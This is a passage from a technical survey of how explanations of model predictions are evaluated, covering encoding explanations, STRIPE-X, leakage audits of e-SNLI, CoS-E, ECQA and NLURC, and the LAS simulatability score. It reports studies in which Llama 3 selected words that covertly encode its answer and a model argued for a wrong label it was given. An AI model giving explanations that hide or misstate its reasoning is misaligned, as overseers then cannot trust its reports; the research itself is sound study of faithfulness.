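These examples have a common structure, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn into a definition. Let v be a set of features and x_v their values. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some values a that it shows with positive probability, the label y and E_v are dependent given x_v = a. In that case:

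P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The explainer's selection of these features reveals information about the label that their values do not. In the film example, a review that contains "the" has a 50% chance of being positive, but that chance rises to 100% if the explainer selected "the" as the word to show.

An explainer that always shows the same features, or picks them by coin flip, does not encode, because its choice does not depend on the input. Readers of a non-encoding explanation can interpret the values shown without considering why those features were chosen, but the explanation may still be unfaithful to the model. For example, an explainer that always shows the first word does so even when the model did not use that word.

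The definition also covers codes that look like reasons. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer could base its label on "not great" but show "terrible", because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review when it appears alone. The reader would then predict the right label from a word that describes the day, not the movie.

### Scores that favour encoding

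Puli and colleagues use their definition to test evaluation methods. They say a score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score, and strongly detects it if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. In their test case, a, b and c are fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. The label copies a 90% of the time if c is 1, and copies b 90% of the time if c is 0. An explainer that shows only the flip that matters, a or b, encodes because it hides c. Seeing that a is 1 makes the label 70% likely to be 1, but knowing that the explainer chose a raises this to 90%.

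ROAR and another method, FRESH, fail even the weak test. As Puli and colleagues formulate them, both check whether the features left out of the explanation still predict the label. Here those features don't, since one is irrelevant and c predicts nothing without the flip that matters, so both methods give the encoding explanation a perfect score. The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has the same weakness. It trains a third network to predict the label from the words left out, and rewards the selector when that network fails. This exposes the code based on first and last words, because the informative words are among those left out, but it would not expose an explainer that hides c.

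EVAL-X passes the weak test but fails the strong one. Puli and colleagues add a penalty to it and call the result STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

EVAL-X here is the average log-probability of the correct label given the values shown. ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between the label and E_v given those values, and is zero only if the explanation does not encode. The weight α sets the size of the penalty. With natural logarithms and their usual α of 20, the formulas give these scores for the coin flips:

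| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the flip that matters | no | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| only the flip that matters | yes | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| only c | no | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation above the one that shows only c, and STRIPE-X reverses the order, as strong detection requires. But seeing c alone doesn't help predict the label, so STRIPE-X ranks a useless explanation above one that is useful but incomplete.

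The weakness of EVAL-X matters in practice because people want short explanations. If the explainer may show only one flip, it scores best under EVAL-X by encoding the answer. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a similar simulation, it left out the branching feature in at least 80% of cases. On images where a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, it left out the patch every time. REAL-X had a perfect record in earlier tests, but those tests let it show as many features as it needed.

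Puli and colleagues prove that every non-encoding explanation has a STRIPE-X score of at least −H(y), the negative of the label's entropy, which is −0.69 for two equally likely labels. A lower score therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate. A higher score does not rule out encoding, because weaker encoding may require a larger α to detect. But a large α also magnifies errors in the estimates, which can give a non-encoding explanation a low score.

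### Encoding by a language model

Puli and colleagues then looked for encoding in explanations by Llama 3, Meta's language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews that each applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to a film. The second sentence of each review was either a closing line or an instruction to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the sentiment about the film and select the words that explained its judgement.

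For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The omitted sentence plays the same role as troponin.

The model's explanations scored −0.497 on EVAL-X and 0.114 on ENCODE-METER, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. This verdict depends on the penalty α, and any value below about 1.7 would have kept the score above the threshold. The pattern of omissions is more direct evidence. It is less clear why the model left the sentence out, because the prompt gave it conflicting instructions to include all the words it had looked at and to select as few words as possible.

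### What carries over to free text

A written explanation can encode the answer in its choice of facts. For example, a writer might mention the weather on days when the ferry sailed and the timetable on days when it did not. Every statement would be true, but a reader who knew the pattern could tell from the topic alone whether the ferry sailed. Label-specific wording in natural language inference datasets can reveal the label in the same way. An explanation can also give a true reason but omit what made it relevant. The warning about retraining also applies to V-information, because the models that estimate it can learn any code the explanations contain.

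EVAL-X is harder to apply to written explanations because it needs random selections from the input, and there is no fixed list of sentences from which to draw a random explanation. Limiting an explanation's length also does little to prevent encoding, since a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000 can distinguish 50,000 labels.

Yet free text can express things that a selection cannot. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly names the winner of a ski event held three years after her debut in 2021. Selecting "3 years after her debut in 2021" would not show how the model reached its answer, but a written explanation could say that the year was 2024 and that she won then. They leave for future work extending their tests to free text and to explainers who see the correct label, as the crowd workers who wrote the CoS-E and e-SNLI explanations did.

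One could adapt their definition to factual statements by comparing what a fact implies about the answer with what the writer's decision to mention it implies. In the ferry example, light wind makes it 90% likely that the ferry sailed. If the writer mentions light wind only on days when the ferry sailed, the mention makes it certain, and the increase from 90% is encoding. But "The answer is yes" would pass this test, because the statement, if true, already settles the label and the decision to make it adds nothing. Free text therefore needs a separate check for answers stated outright, which are the most obvious form of leakage.

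## Audits of explanation datasets

The simplest way to catch explanations that state the answer outright is to hide the question and see whether a reader can still pick the right answer from the explanation and the list of options. If so, the explanation leaks in the broad sense that Hase and colleagues use. Researchers have run this explanation-only test on several collections of human explanations. Models train on the same collections to produce explanations, so they can also learn any defects the human explanations have.

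### Five datasets

e-SNLI adds explanations to SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label. In one pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis has the adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues had workers highlight the words that mattered for the label before they wrote anything. They also asked for explanations that make sense without the two sentences. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

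CoS-E contains explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question and required each to have at least four words. Version 1.0 has explanations for 8,560 questions with three options each, and version 1.11 has them for 10,962 questions with five. One question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

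ECQA explains the same 10,962 questions in about 50 words each on average, compared with about 7 in CoS-E. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, hired a firm whose annotators saw the correct answer and wrote facts supporting it, facts against the other options, and a paragraph combining them. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and the answer is "air". The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA paragraph defines a frisbee as a disc designed for skimming through the air. It adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and that the remaining options, a roof and a tree, are possible only after play. Three judges compared 100 pairs of explanations and preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases.

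StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that do not spell out the steps needed to answer them. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", for example, a reader needs to know when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Annotators supplied such facts. Neither fact states the answer, which makes it convenient to add leaks to the dataset deliberately.

Each question in QuaRTz has two options and a general statement that helps to answer it. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Its statement is that when two substances fill the same volume, the denser one is heavier. The reader still has to know that feathers are less dense than bricks, and the only option that appears in the statement, "heavier", is wrong. Sun and colleagues treat these statements as explanations, although they were not originally meant to be.

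The explanations in all five datasets are for the gold label, not a model's prediction. An audit can therefore check them for leakage and soundness but not for faithfulness, because there is no model whose process they could reflect.

### Predicting answers from explanations alone

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained separate copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to predict the gold label from the question, the explanation, or both. For CoS-E, the explanation-only copy also saw the answer options. They then tested the models on human explanations that had not been in the training data:

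| Dataset | Random guessing | Question alone | Explanation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 33.33% | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 33.33% | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 20.00% | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% |

On all three datasets, the answer was easier to predict from the explanation alone than from the question alone. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues had already reached 96.83% accuracy from the explanation alone with an older kind of network, and they took this as a sign that one can usually tell which label an explanation is for.

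Hase and colleagues used the same kind of test to estimate leakage, which their adjusted score then controls for. Their T5 simulator correctly predicted the label from the explanation alone for about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. These rates include lucky guesses, since random guessing among three options is right a third of the time. If the simulator guesses at random whenever an explanation doesn't leak the label, the true leakage rates would be roughly 95% and 78%. The same correction lowers the 68.63% figure for CoS-E v1.11, which has five options, to about 61%.

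Wiegreffe and colleagues focused more on what the explanation lacked. Without the question about hamburgers, a model must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" using only the explanation that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. Adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points on CoS-E v1.11, 6 on v1.0 and 1 on e-SNLI. They attributed the small gain on e-SNLI to its instructions, which asked annotators for self-contained explanations. They concluded that explanations for reasoning tasks are often insufficient on their own, and that such tasks are poorly served by systems that write an explanation and then answer from it without the question.

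When Rajani and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose an answer from a CoS-E explanation without the question, the workers were right about 52% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a model the researchers trained on the same task. The model had thousands of explanations to learn from, so it could pick up patterns that a newcomer would miss. The workers may also have been careless. In v1.0, 58% of explanations contain the correct answer, so workers could often have found it by matching words, although some explanations also mention wrong options.

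The words that annotators highlighted in CoS-E questions also improved accuracy. A model that saw the question and the highlighted words answered 70.0% correctly, compared with 63.8% for one that saw only the question. The highlights repeat words already in the question, so the additional information must lie in which words the annotators chose. The accuracy figures do not show whether those choices drew the model's attention to what mattered or encoded the answer, as a selector's choices do when it knows the label.

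### Templates, copies and duplicates

The template search in e-SNLI used a list of sentence patterns for each label. One pattern for contradiction was "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues flagged an explanation if fewer than ten small edits would turn it into one of these patterns, so longer variations could go unflagged. *NILE* (2020), which trains a model on e-SNLI, drops every training example whose explanation contains the whole premise or hypothesis. That leaves about 532,000 of the 549,367 examples, so about 3% of explanations still copied a full sentence after e-SNLI was repaired.

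Removing templates does not remove label-specific wording. Another e-SNLI explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The phrase "does not imply" hints at the neutral label, but deleting it would remove the argument too.

Camburu and colleagues also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones, and reported an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment, at 19.55%. Workers often gave only one of several required reasons, or repeated the hypothesis when the premise nearly contained it. Yet models predict the wrong label from only 2% to 3% of e-SNLI explanations, so many of the faulty explanations evidently still reveal the label.

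The defects in CoS-E v1.11 are cruder. One question asks what you fill with ink to print, and the explanation for the answer, "printer", is "health complications". Wiegreffe and Marasović report that this explanation appears 134 times and "rivers flow trough valleys" 529 times, which suggests that some annotators were pasting the same text into every box. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear another 522 times. Together, these explanations make up about 11% of the dataset.

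Other explanations point to the wrong answer. Hase and colleagues quote a question about when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the other options.

Unrelated text of this kind lowers the explanation-only score, so a low score is not a sign of quality. CoS-E v1.11 has the lowest score in the table partly because it has more options, but also because many of its explanations are unrelated to the question. This also makes the 12-point gain from adding the question harder to interpret. A model given "rivers flow trough valleys" needs the question to answer sensibly, but that does not show that the explanation and the question complement each other. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, version 1.0 does not have this problem, so its 6-point gain is better evidence that a model needs the question even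 when the explanation is sensible.

### What people made of the explanations

Sun and colleagues asked whether explanations supply background knowledge or only reveal the answer. In their first study, crowd workers compared the CoS-E and ECQA explanations for 120 questions, with three workers judging each pair. By majority vote, 85.8% of ECQA explanations supplied background knowledge and 83.3% leaked the answer. The figures for CoS-E were 30.0% and 43.3%. The dataset that people found more useful also leaked more, so leakage is a poor proxy for bad explanations.

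These judgements were not very stable. Agreement between workers ranged from 0.26 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judgements also depended on the comparison. When the researchers repeated the study with the same 120 questions but set the ECQA explanations beside machine-written ones, the share of ECQA explanations judged to supply background knowledge fell from 85.8% to 62.6%.

A second study gave workers a task instead of asking for their opinions. They saw an explanation and the answer options, without the question, and either picked an answer or chose "cannot tell". They picked the correct answer for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA explanations, and agreement rose to 0.73. The CoS-E figure is lower than the T5 model's 68.63% on the same version of the dataset, but the model had no "cannot tell" option. Replacing every failure with a random guess would have raised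 the workers' score to about 54%, so this difference does not explain the whole gap.

In a third study, the researchers wrote vacuous alternatives to 100 explanations from each dataset. For a question about where to find clothes that aren't pants, the alternative simply stated that a human can find them at a dress shop. Workers chose which version they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge:

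| Dataset | Original explanation | Vacuous sentence | Neither | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 3% | 5% | 92% | 0% |
| ECQA | 73% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

So people could tell the ECQA explanations from vacuous ones most of the time, even though both kinds usually gave away the answer. An explanation-only score cannot measure that preference.

### How much help remains without leakage

Sun and colleagues then tested whether explanations that do not leak the answer help a model. For CoS-E, they left the explanations unedited. One researcher sorted all 1,221 explanations in the v1.11 validation set by hand, by whether they leaked the answer and whether they supplied background knowledge, and three colleagues checked a sample of 100. Only 59 explanations (4.83%) supplied background knowledge without leaking the answer. Another 547 leaked the answer and supplied no background knowledge.

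They trained one T5 model on questions without explanations, and others with explanations attached to between 5% and 100% of the training questions. At test time, every model received explanations. The accuracies below are for CoS-E, and those in the 5% column are averages of three runs:

| Explanations in the test | Number | No explanations in training | 5% in training | 100% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
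| background, no leak | 59 | 40.68% | 59.89% | 71.19% |
| background and leak | 82 | 46.34% | 87.40% | 97.56% |
| neither | 533 | 45.97% | 54.72% | 57.97% |
| leak, no background | 547 | 46.80% | 89.03% | 96.34% |

The paper's best-known result comes from the first row. Training with 5% of the explanations raised accuracy on the 59 non-leaking examples from 40.68% to 59.89%. This is a relative improvement of 47.22%, but a gain of only 19 percentage points, or about 11 more correct answers. The three runs varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 5.24 points.

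The baseline is also too low for a fair comparison. The model trained without explanations answered 57.00% of the full test set correctly when it saw only the question, but 46.11% when it also saw a CoS-E explanation, evidently because the added text was unfamiliar. In the preprint, Sun and colleagues leave this model out of some comparisons because it wasn't trained with explanations, but they still use it to calculate the 47%.

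The third row shows roughly how much this matters. Its explanations neither leak nor supply background knowledge, yet training with 5% of explanations still raised accuracy by almost 9 points, probably mostly because the model learned to ignore useless text. If the same effect accounts for 9 of the 19 points in the first row, about 10 remain, or six questions. Non-leaking background knowledge keeps its advantage when all the training questions have explanations, with 71.19% accuracy against 57.97% for useless text. But the rows contain different questions, and the first has only 59.

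After full training, accuracy was 97.56% for explanations that leaked the answer and supplied background knowledge, and 96.34% for those that only leaked it. A score based on these accuracies could hardly distinguish a relevant fact that mentions the answer from an explanation that only leaks it, such as "discount shop retail shop".

Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each ECQA explanation so that the correct option no longer always came first. Shuffling the test explanations lowered the accuracy of a model trained with 5% of the unshuffled explanations from 93.94% to 76.66%. Training with shuffled explanations instead raised accuracy on shuffled ones to 86.35%, and to 96.56% when every training question had a shuffled explanation.

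Shuffling removes the positional cue but leaves the name of the answer in the text. According to the paper's abstract, after controlling for leakage, 5% of explanations improved performance by 57.14% for ECQA. That number matches the relative rise from 54.95% to 86.35% on the shuffled explanations, most of which still leak the answer according to the paper's human study, so it does not measure how much explanations help without leakage. The fully trained model had also come to depend on explanations. Without them, it answered 38.08% of questions correctly, compared with 57.00% for the model that never had any.

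QuaRTz provides a better control because its statements should not reveal the answer by design. The results are more modest:

| Explanations in training | Question alone | Question and statement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.88% | 38.27% |
| 5% | 66.20% | 67.86% |
| 30% | 67.13% | 71.51% |
| 100% | 64.67% | 81.51% |

With statements for 5% of the training questions, the model did slightly worse than one that never saw a statement. With statements for all the training questions, it reached 81.51%, almost 11 points above the model without statements. Non-leaking explanations can help a model considerably, but the QuaRTz results don't show that 5% is enough.

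### Explanations written by models

Machine-written explanations can leak an answer just as human ones do, and the answer may be wrong. Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write explanations in the style of CoS-E and ECQA from the question and options. Human judges found that these leaked the correct answer less often than the originals (64% against 89% for ECQA), but also supplied background knowledge less often. Models trained and tested with the generated explanations had accuracy below 47%, compared with 57.00% for the model that used only questions. Leaking the correct answer less often did not make the explanations better, because what replaced it was often unhelpful.

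More recent datasets use larger models and usually show them the answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* introduces NLURC, a collection of 252,507 Chinese explanations for 34 datasets, including ones for sentiment, stance and paraphrase detection. Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, wrote them from prompts that included the correct label and an instruction to end with a verdict. The researchers discarded explanations whose verdict differed from the label, so every remaining explanation should state the label in its last sentence. An explanation-only test would therefore give the collection a near-perfect score regardless of the reasoning.

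The researchers did not want models trained on these explanations to write as if the answer were already given, so they searched for phrases such as "supports the given label" and "aligns with the given label". Annotators then deleted the sentences containing these phrases or rewrote explanations that worked backward from the label. About 0.5% of the explanations needed such edits.

Despite that low rate, the other explanations may still depend on the label, because the search finds only texts in which the model mentions having been given an answer. Rewriting those texts hides the fact that the model had the answer when it wrote them. In 2026, Lee and colleagues found that a model that had seen the answer to a mathematics problem tended to state it earlier in its solution. A search for phrases about "the given label" would miss that.

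In one example from NLURC, a model defended a wrong label. The researchers gave it two questions that both asked what "lily" means, along with the label "unmatched". The model acknowledged that the questions had the same intent, but then argued that some broader context might require more precise wording and concluded that they did not match. The explanation reveals the label perfectly, but its argument is bad. The researchers therefore worked hard to correct the labels before generating any explanations.

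### Good arguments that fail the leakage test

"Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" is a sound reason that also reveals its label, like the argument about the woman in the park. An explanation-only test cannot distinguish it from a template that reveals the same label without giving a reason. Camburu and colleagues asked workers for self-contained explanations, so their 96.83% partly measures how well the workers followed instructions.

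*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) presents a rubric for judging the reasons in an explanation, with separate items for evidence and coherence. In one pair of examples, both explanations start with "The right answer is C". One then describes what happens after someone bowls a ball, while the other remarks that C is the final part of the sequence. Only the description counts as evidence. In another pair, an explanation for the answer D concludes that a passage only implies that someone called Liu likes chemistry, and the faulty version changes "chemistry" to "cheese". All four explanations name the answer, so an explanation-only test would score them equally.

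Explanations should arguably still reveal something about reasoning, because good ones are hard to produce by shortcut. In SNLI, certain words in the hypothesis are strong clues to the label. For instance, "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write an explanation from it. On the same 100 test examples, the first model got 66 labels right, but the second model's explanations scored only 6.83 points out of 100. A model that relies on such clues will therefore usually fail to explain its answers correctly. But the researchers found this failure by reading the explanations, and a label score might not have exposed it.

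In another experiment, they trained two models to write an explanation from a sentence pair, and a separate network to predict the label from that explanation alone. Only one of the two models used attention, which let it refer back to individual words in the sentences. The hand-graded correctness of their explanations was 64.27% with attention and 49.8% without. In one faulty explanation, the model without attention changed firefighters coming out of a subway station to firefighters "putting out of a subway station", and the network still predicted the correct label. Label accuracy over the whole test set was nearly the same for both, at 81.71% with attention and 81.59% without.

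## Simulator experiments that correct for leakage

A simulator's accuracy can stay the same when explanations get worse, as it did when Camburu and colleagues removed attention from their model. In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), a score meant to measure what an explanation contributes beyond revealing the label.

### How LAS works

Hase and colleagues drew a causal diagram in which three things affect whether the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer: the question, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation gives away that answer. They wanted to measure only the effect of the meaning, so they had to remove the effects of the other two.

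They removed the question's effect by subtracting a baseline. Let x be the question, e the explanation and ŷ the model's answer. Write 1[ŷ | x, e] for a quantity that is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer from the question and explanation together, and 0 if it does not. The quantity 1[ŷ | x] is the same for the question alone. The informativeness of a single explanation, or its gain, is then:

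gain = 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]

The gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference.

To deal with leakage, they gave the simulator the explanation-only test. The result is the leakage indicator:

k = 1[ŷ | e]

An explanation counts as leaking if k = 1 and as non-leaking if k = 0. The score is the unweighted average of the two groups' average gains:

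LAS₀ = average gain over explanations with k = 0

LAS₁ = average gain over explanations with k = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations, and 900 of them leak the answer. Those 900 raise the simulator's accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the other 100 lower it by 10 points.

| Group | Explanations | Gain (points) | Weight in raw gain | Weight in LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
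| leaking | 900 | +6 | 90% | 50% |
| non-leaking | 100 | −10 | 10% | 50% |

The raw gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10, or 4.4 points, which suggests that the explanations help. The LAS is (6 − 10)/2, or −2 points, because explanations that did not give away the answer misled the simulator more often than they helped it.

Hase and colleagues trained a T5 model, the simulator, to predict the task model's answers. During training they hid the question in some examples and the explanation in others, so that the same simulator could predict from the question, the explanation, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did worse on questions alone than a model trained only on questions. That would have lowered the baseline and made explanations look more helpful than they were.

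An explanation can have a gain of 1 without being sound. One CommonsenseQA question asks where John found his old water hose, given that it was near his car. A model's explanation for "garage" was that "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This is false, but it leaked the answer and had a gain of 1.

### Results for people and models

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four models built on T5. Two were joint models, which learned to answer questions and write explanations with the same network. One wrote its explanation from the question alone, and the other also used its own answer. The remaining two were two-stage models, in which one network wrote explanations and a second used them to choose an answer. One wrote a single explanation from the question alone. The other wrote an explanation for every option, and its second network scored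 each option together with its explanation.

The table shows the simulator's accuracy when given the question and explanation, and the LAS in points with its 95% margin of error. For human explanations, the simulator had to predict the human label.

| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
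| joint, question alone | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| joint, question and answer | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| two-stage, question alone | 93.87% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| two-stage, one per option | 99.84% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

On CommonsenseQA, the joint model that used its own answer had a higher simulator accuracy than people did, but its LAS was 16 points lower, so adjusting for leakage reversed their order. LAS also differed from BLEU, which earlier researchers had used to judge explanations by their word overlap with a human reference text. On SNLI, the four models' BLEU scores were all between 19 and 21, while their LAS ranged from −15.83 to 6.74.

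The same joint model reached 99.97% accuracy on SNLI, or about three mistakes in 9,824 test pairs, but a LAS of only 4.34. When a simulator is almost always right with the explanation, the gain in each group is roughly the proportion of answers it could not predict from the question alone. A low score then mostly reflects how easy the answers were to predict without the explanation, and does not mean that the explanations were nearly useless to the simulator.

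Explanations that used an answer scored higher than those written from the question alone. Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two more random seeds, and this held for both kinds of model on both datasets in all three runs. One likely reason is that an explanation written for a given answer will usually support it, whereas one written from the question alone may support an option that the model does not choose. Most of the joint model's poor score came from non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator.

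This advantage provides little evidence about faithfulness. The joint model writes its explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. The two-stage model does use explanations to choose an answer, but it writes explanations defending the wrong options just as readily.

The exact scores were less stable than this ranking. The joint model scored −15.83 on SNLI in one run, but −5.55 and −4.66 in the other two. Human explanations on SNLI scored from 1.68 to 5.34, and their score fell to −1.09 ± 2.69 when a different language model, RoBERTa, was the simulator. Their scores on CommonsenseQA were steadier, at 14.73, 15.46 and 16.16.

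### Checks against human judgement

Three of the paper's authors then took the simulator's place for 600 examples, partly to check whether T5 was a reasonable stand-in for a person. For each example, they made one prediction from the question, one from the explanation and one from both, for a total of 1,800 responses. No one saw the same example in more than one of these forms.

The human and automatic leakage indicators had a rank correlation of 0.53, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements involved explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The human simulators could predict the answer from 87 of those 214 explanations (41%). The group meant to measure the effect of explanations without leakage therefore contained many that leaked to a human reader.

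The correlation between T5's gain and the human gain from each explanation was only 0.29. When T5's gain was 1, the human gain was also 1 in just 31% of cases. Usually it was 0, often because a person could already predict the answer from the question. The two gains matched for 58.5% of the examples, but the human gain was 0 for 73% of all examples, so always guessing 0 would have matched people more often. People were better at predicting human answers, and T5 was better at predicting the models' answers, with an average difference of about 13 points.

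In a separate study, crowd workers rated explanations from all five sources from 1 to 5. Hase and colleagues removed careless workers, which left 902 ratings. The ratings had no clear relationship with the gain. Among non-leaking SNLI explanations, for example, the average rating was 2.61 for those that helped the simulator and 2.78 for those that misled it, a difference well within the margin of error.

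Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. In a regression on the simulator's three predictions, ratings were 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI when the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Workers probably weren't rewarding bare restatements, since the instructions told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. The result is consistent with Hase and colleagues' view that good explanations tend to leak. The ratings do not show that these explanations were sound, because the instructions asked workers to judge how well an explanation supported the answer, not whether it was literally true.

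### Problems with the two groups

LAS is still used. For example, *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applies it to explanations from prompted models. But LAS divides explanations into two equally weighted groups, which causes several problems.

A small group can dominate the result because LAS gives both groups equal weight. In the example with 1,000 explanations, changing the gain of one non-leaking explanation by 1 moves the LAS by half a point, nine times as much as the same change to a leaking one. Hase and colleagues chose equal weights to avoid favouring the larger group, and they reported margins of error to show the resulting uncertainty. The joint model that used its own answer scored 2.70 on the SNLI validation set, with a margin of error of 8.59 points.

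If every explanation leaks, LAS₀ has no explanations to average, so the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that one explanation determines half the score and can move it by 50 points in either direction. This matters in practice because a model that ends every explanation with its answer would leave the non-leaking group empty or nearly so. Publishing LAS₀, LAS₁ and the size of each group would at least show when a group is too small.

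Like any explanation-only test, the leakage indicator puts sound arguments that reveal their label in the same group as bare restatements of the answer. This may not penalize the arguments, since leaking explanations still count for half of the score. But no argument in that group can score higher than a restatement, which has a gain of 1 whenever the simulator would otherwise have been wrong. LAS limits how much a model can gain by restating its answers, but it does not remove the reward.

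Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a case where this may have mattered. They worked with a version of natural language inference that has an image as the premise, and restricted what their explanation generator could see:

| What the generator saw | LAS (points) |
|---|---|
| image, hypothesis and label | 4.7 |
| hypothesis only | −3.5 |
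| image only | −6.3 |
| label only | 6.8 |

A generator given only the word "contradiction", without the image or the hypothesis, can produce a relevant reason only by luck. Yet its explanations had the highest LAS. The 2.1-point gap is small compared with the variation between Hase and colleagues' runs, but a score that controlled for leakage should have shown a large gap in the other direction. Sia and colleagues warn that averaging over the groups may not be enough when leakage is very common.

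A subtler problem is that an explanation's wording determines which group it belongs to. Suppose 500 non-leaking explanations correct 50 of the simulator's predictions, 500 leaking ones correct 100, and none makes a correct prediction wrong. LAS₀ is 10, LAS₁ is 20, and the LAS is 15. Now suppose 100 of the non-leaking explanations, including the 50 that helped, are given a closing sentence that names the answer, and the simulator's predictions from question and explanation together stay the same. The 400 explanations left in the non-leaking group correct no predictions, so LAS₀ is 0. The 600 in the leaking group correct 150, so LAS₁ is 25. The LAS falls to 12.5, although the explanations are just as helpful as before, with a raw gain of 15 points both times.

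In the causal diagram, an explanation's meaning can change the indicator by making the answer easy to infer. Holding the indicator fixed then removes part of the effect that LAS is supposed to measure. The groups can also contain different kinds of question. Hase and colleagues noticed that explanations from the two-stage model that used the question alone tended to leak when the answer was already easy to guess. Those explanations could do little to improve the simulator's accuracy, regardless of their quality. Comparing two versions of the same explanation, one with the leak and one without, would avoid both problems because the question and the reasons would stay the same.

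Hase and colleagues also divided the explanations into as many as 100 groups instead of two, based on the estimated probability of the answer given the explanation alone. The LAS typically changed by less than a point, and the ranking of methods almost always stayed the same. So the results do not depend much on where the line between leaking and non-leaking falls. However, the groups still depend on the explanation, and they do not separate arguments from restatements.

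### Simulators that can do without the explanation

The baseline also causes problems when the simulator is good at the task. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) studied this in *FRAME* by testing explanations that restate the answer. They reasoned that nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so a measure of consistency should give a restatement the highest score. LAS has nearly the opposite aim, but the test is still useful because the right result is known in advance.

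On e-SNLI, restating the task model's answer raised accuracy by 9.10 points for a pretrained simulator and by 54.77 points for one that started with random weights. The restatement was equally informative in both cases, but the pretrained simulator could already predict most of the answers. Its score for restatements also differed by 33 points between questions the task model got right and those it got wrong, compared with about 2 points for the simulator without pretraining. A pretrained simulator tends to guess the correct answer, so an explanation can raise its accuracy more when the task model is wrong. Two task models with equally good explanations can therefore get different scores because one makes more mistakes.

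Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in people. They gave five annotators 50 CommonsenseQA questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted forward one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The annotators could not use their general knowledge on the encoded questions and had to learn from examples. Restating the answer improved their accuracy by 51.6 points on the plain English questions and 71.6 points on the encoded ones.

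Chan and colleagues propose a better measure of consistency, but they recommend that research on explanations move beyond consistency. An explanation that only restates the answer gets the best possible score but shows almost nothing about how the model reasoned. They add that using the score as evidence of faithfulness assumes that the simulator reasons much like the model it is predicting.

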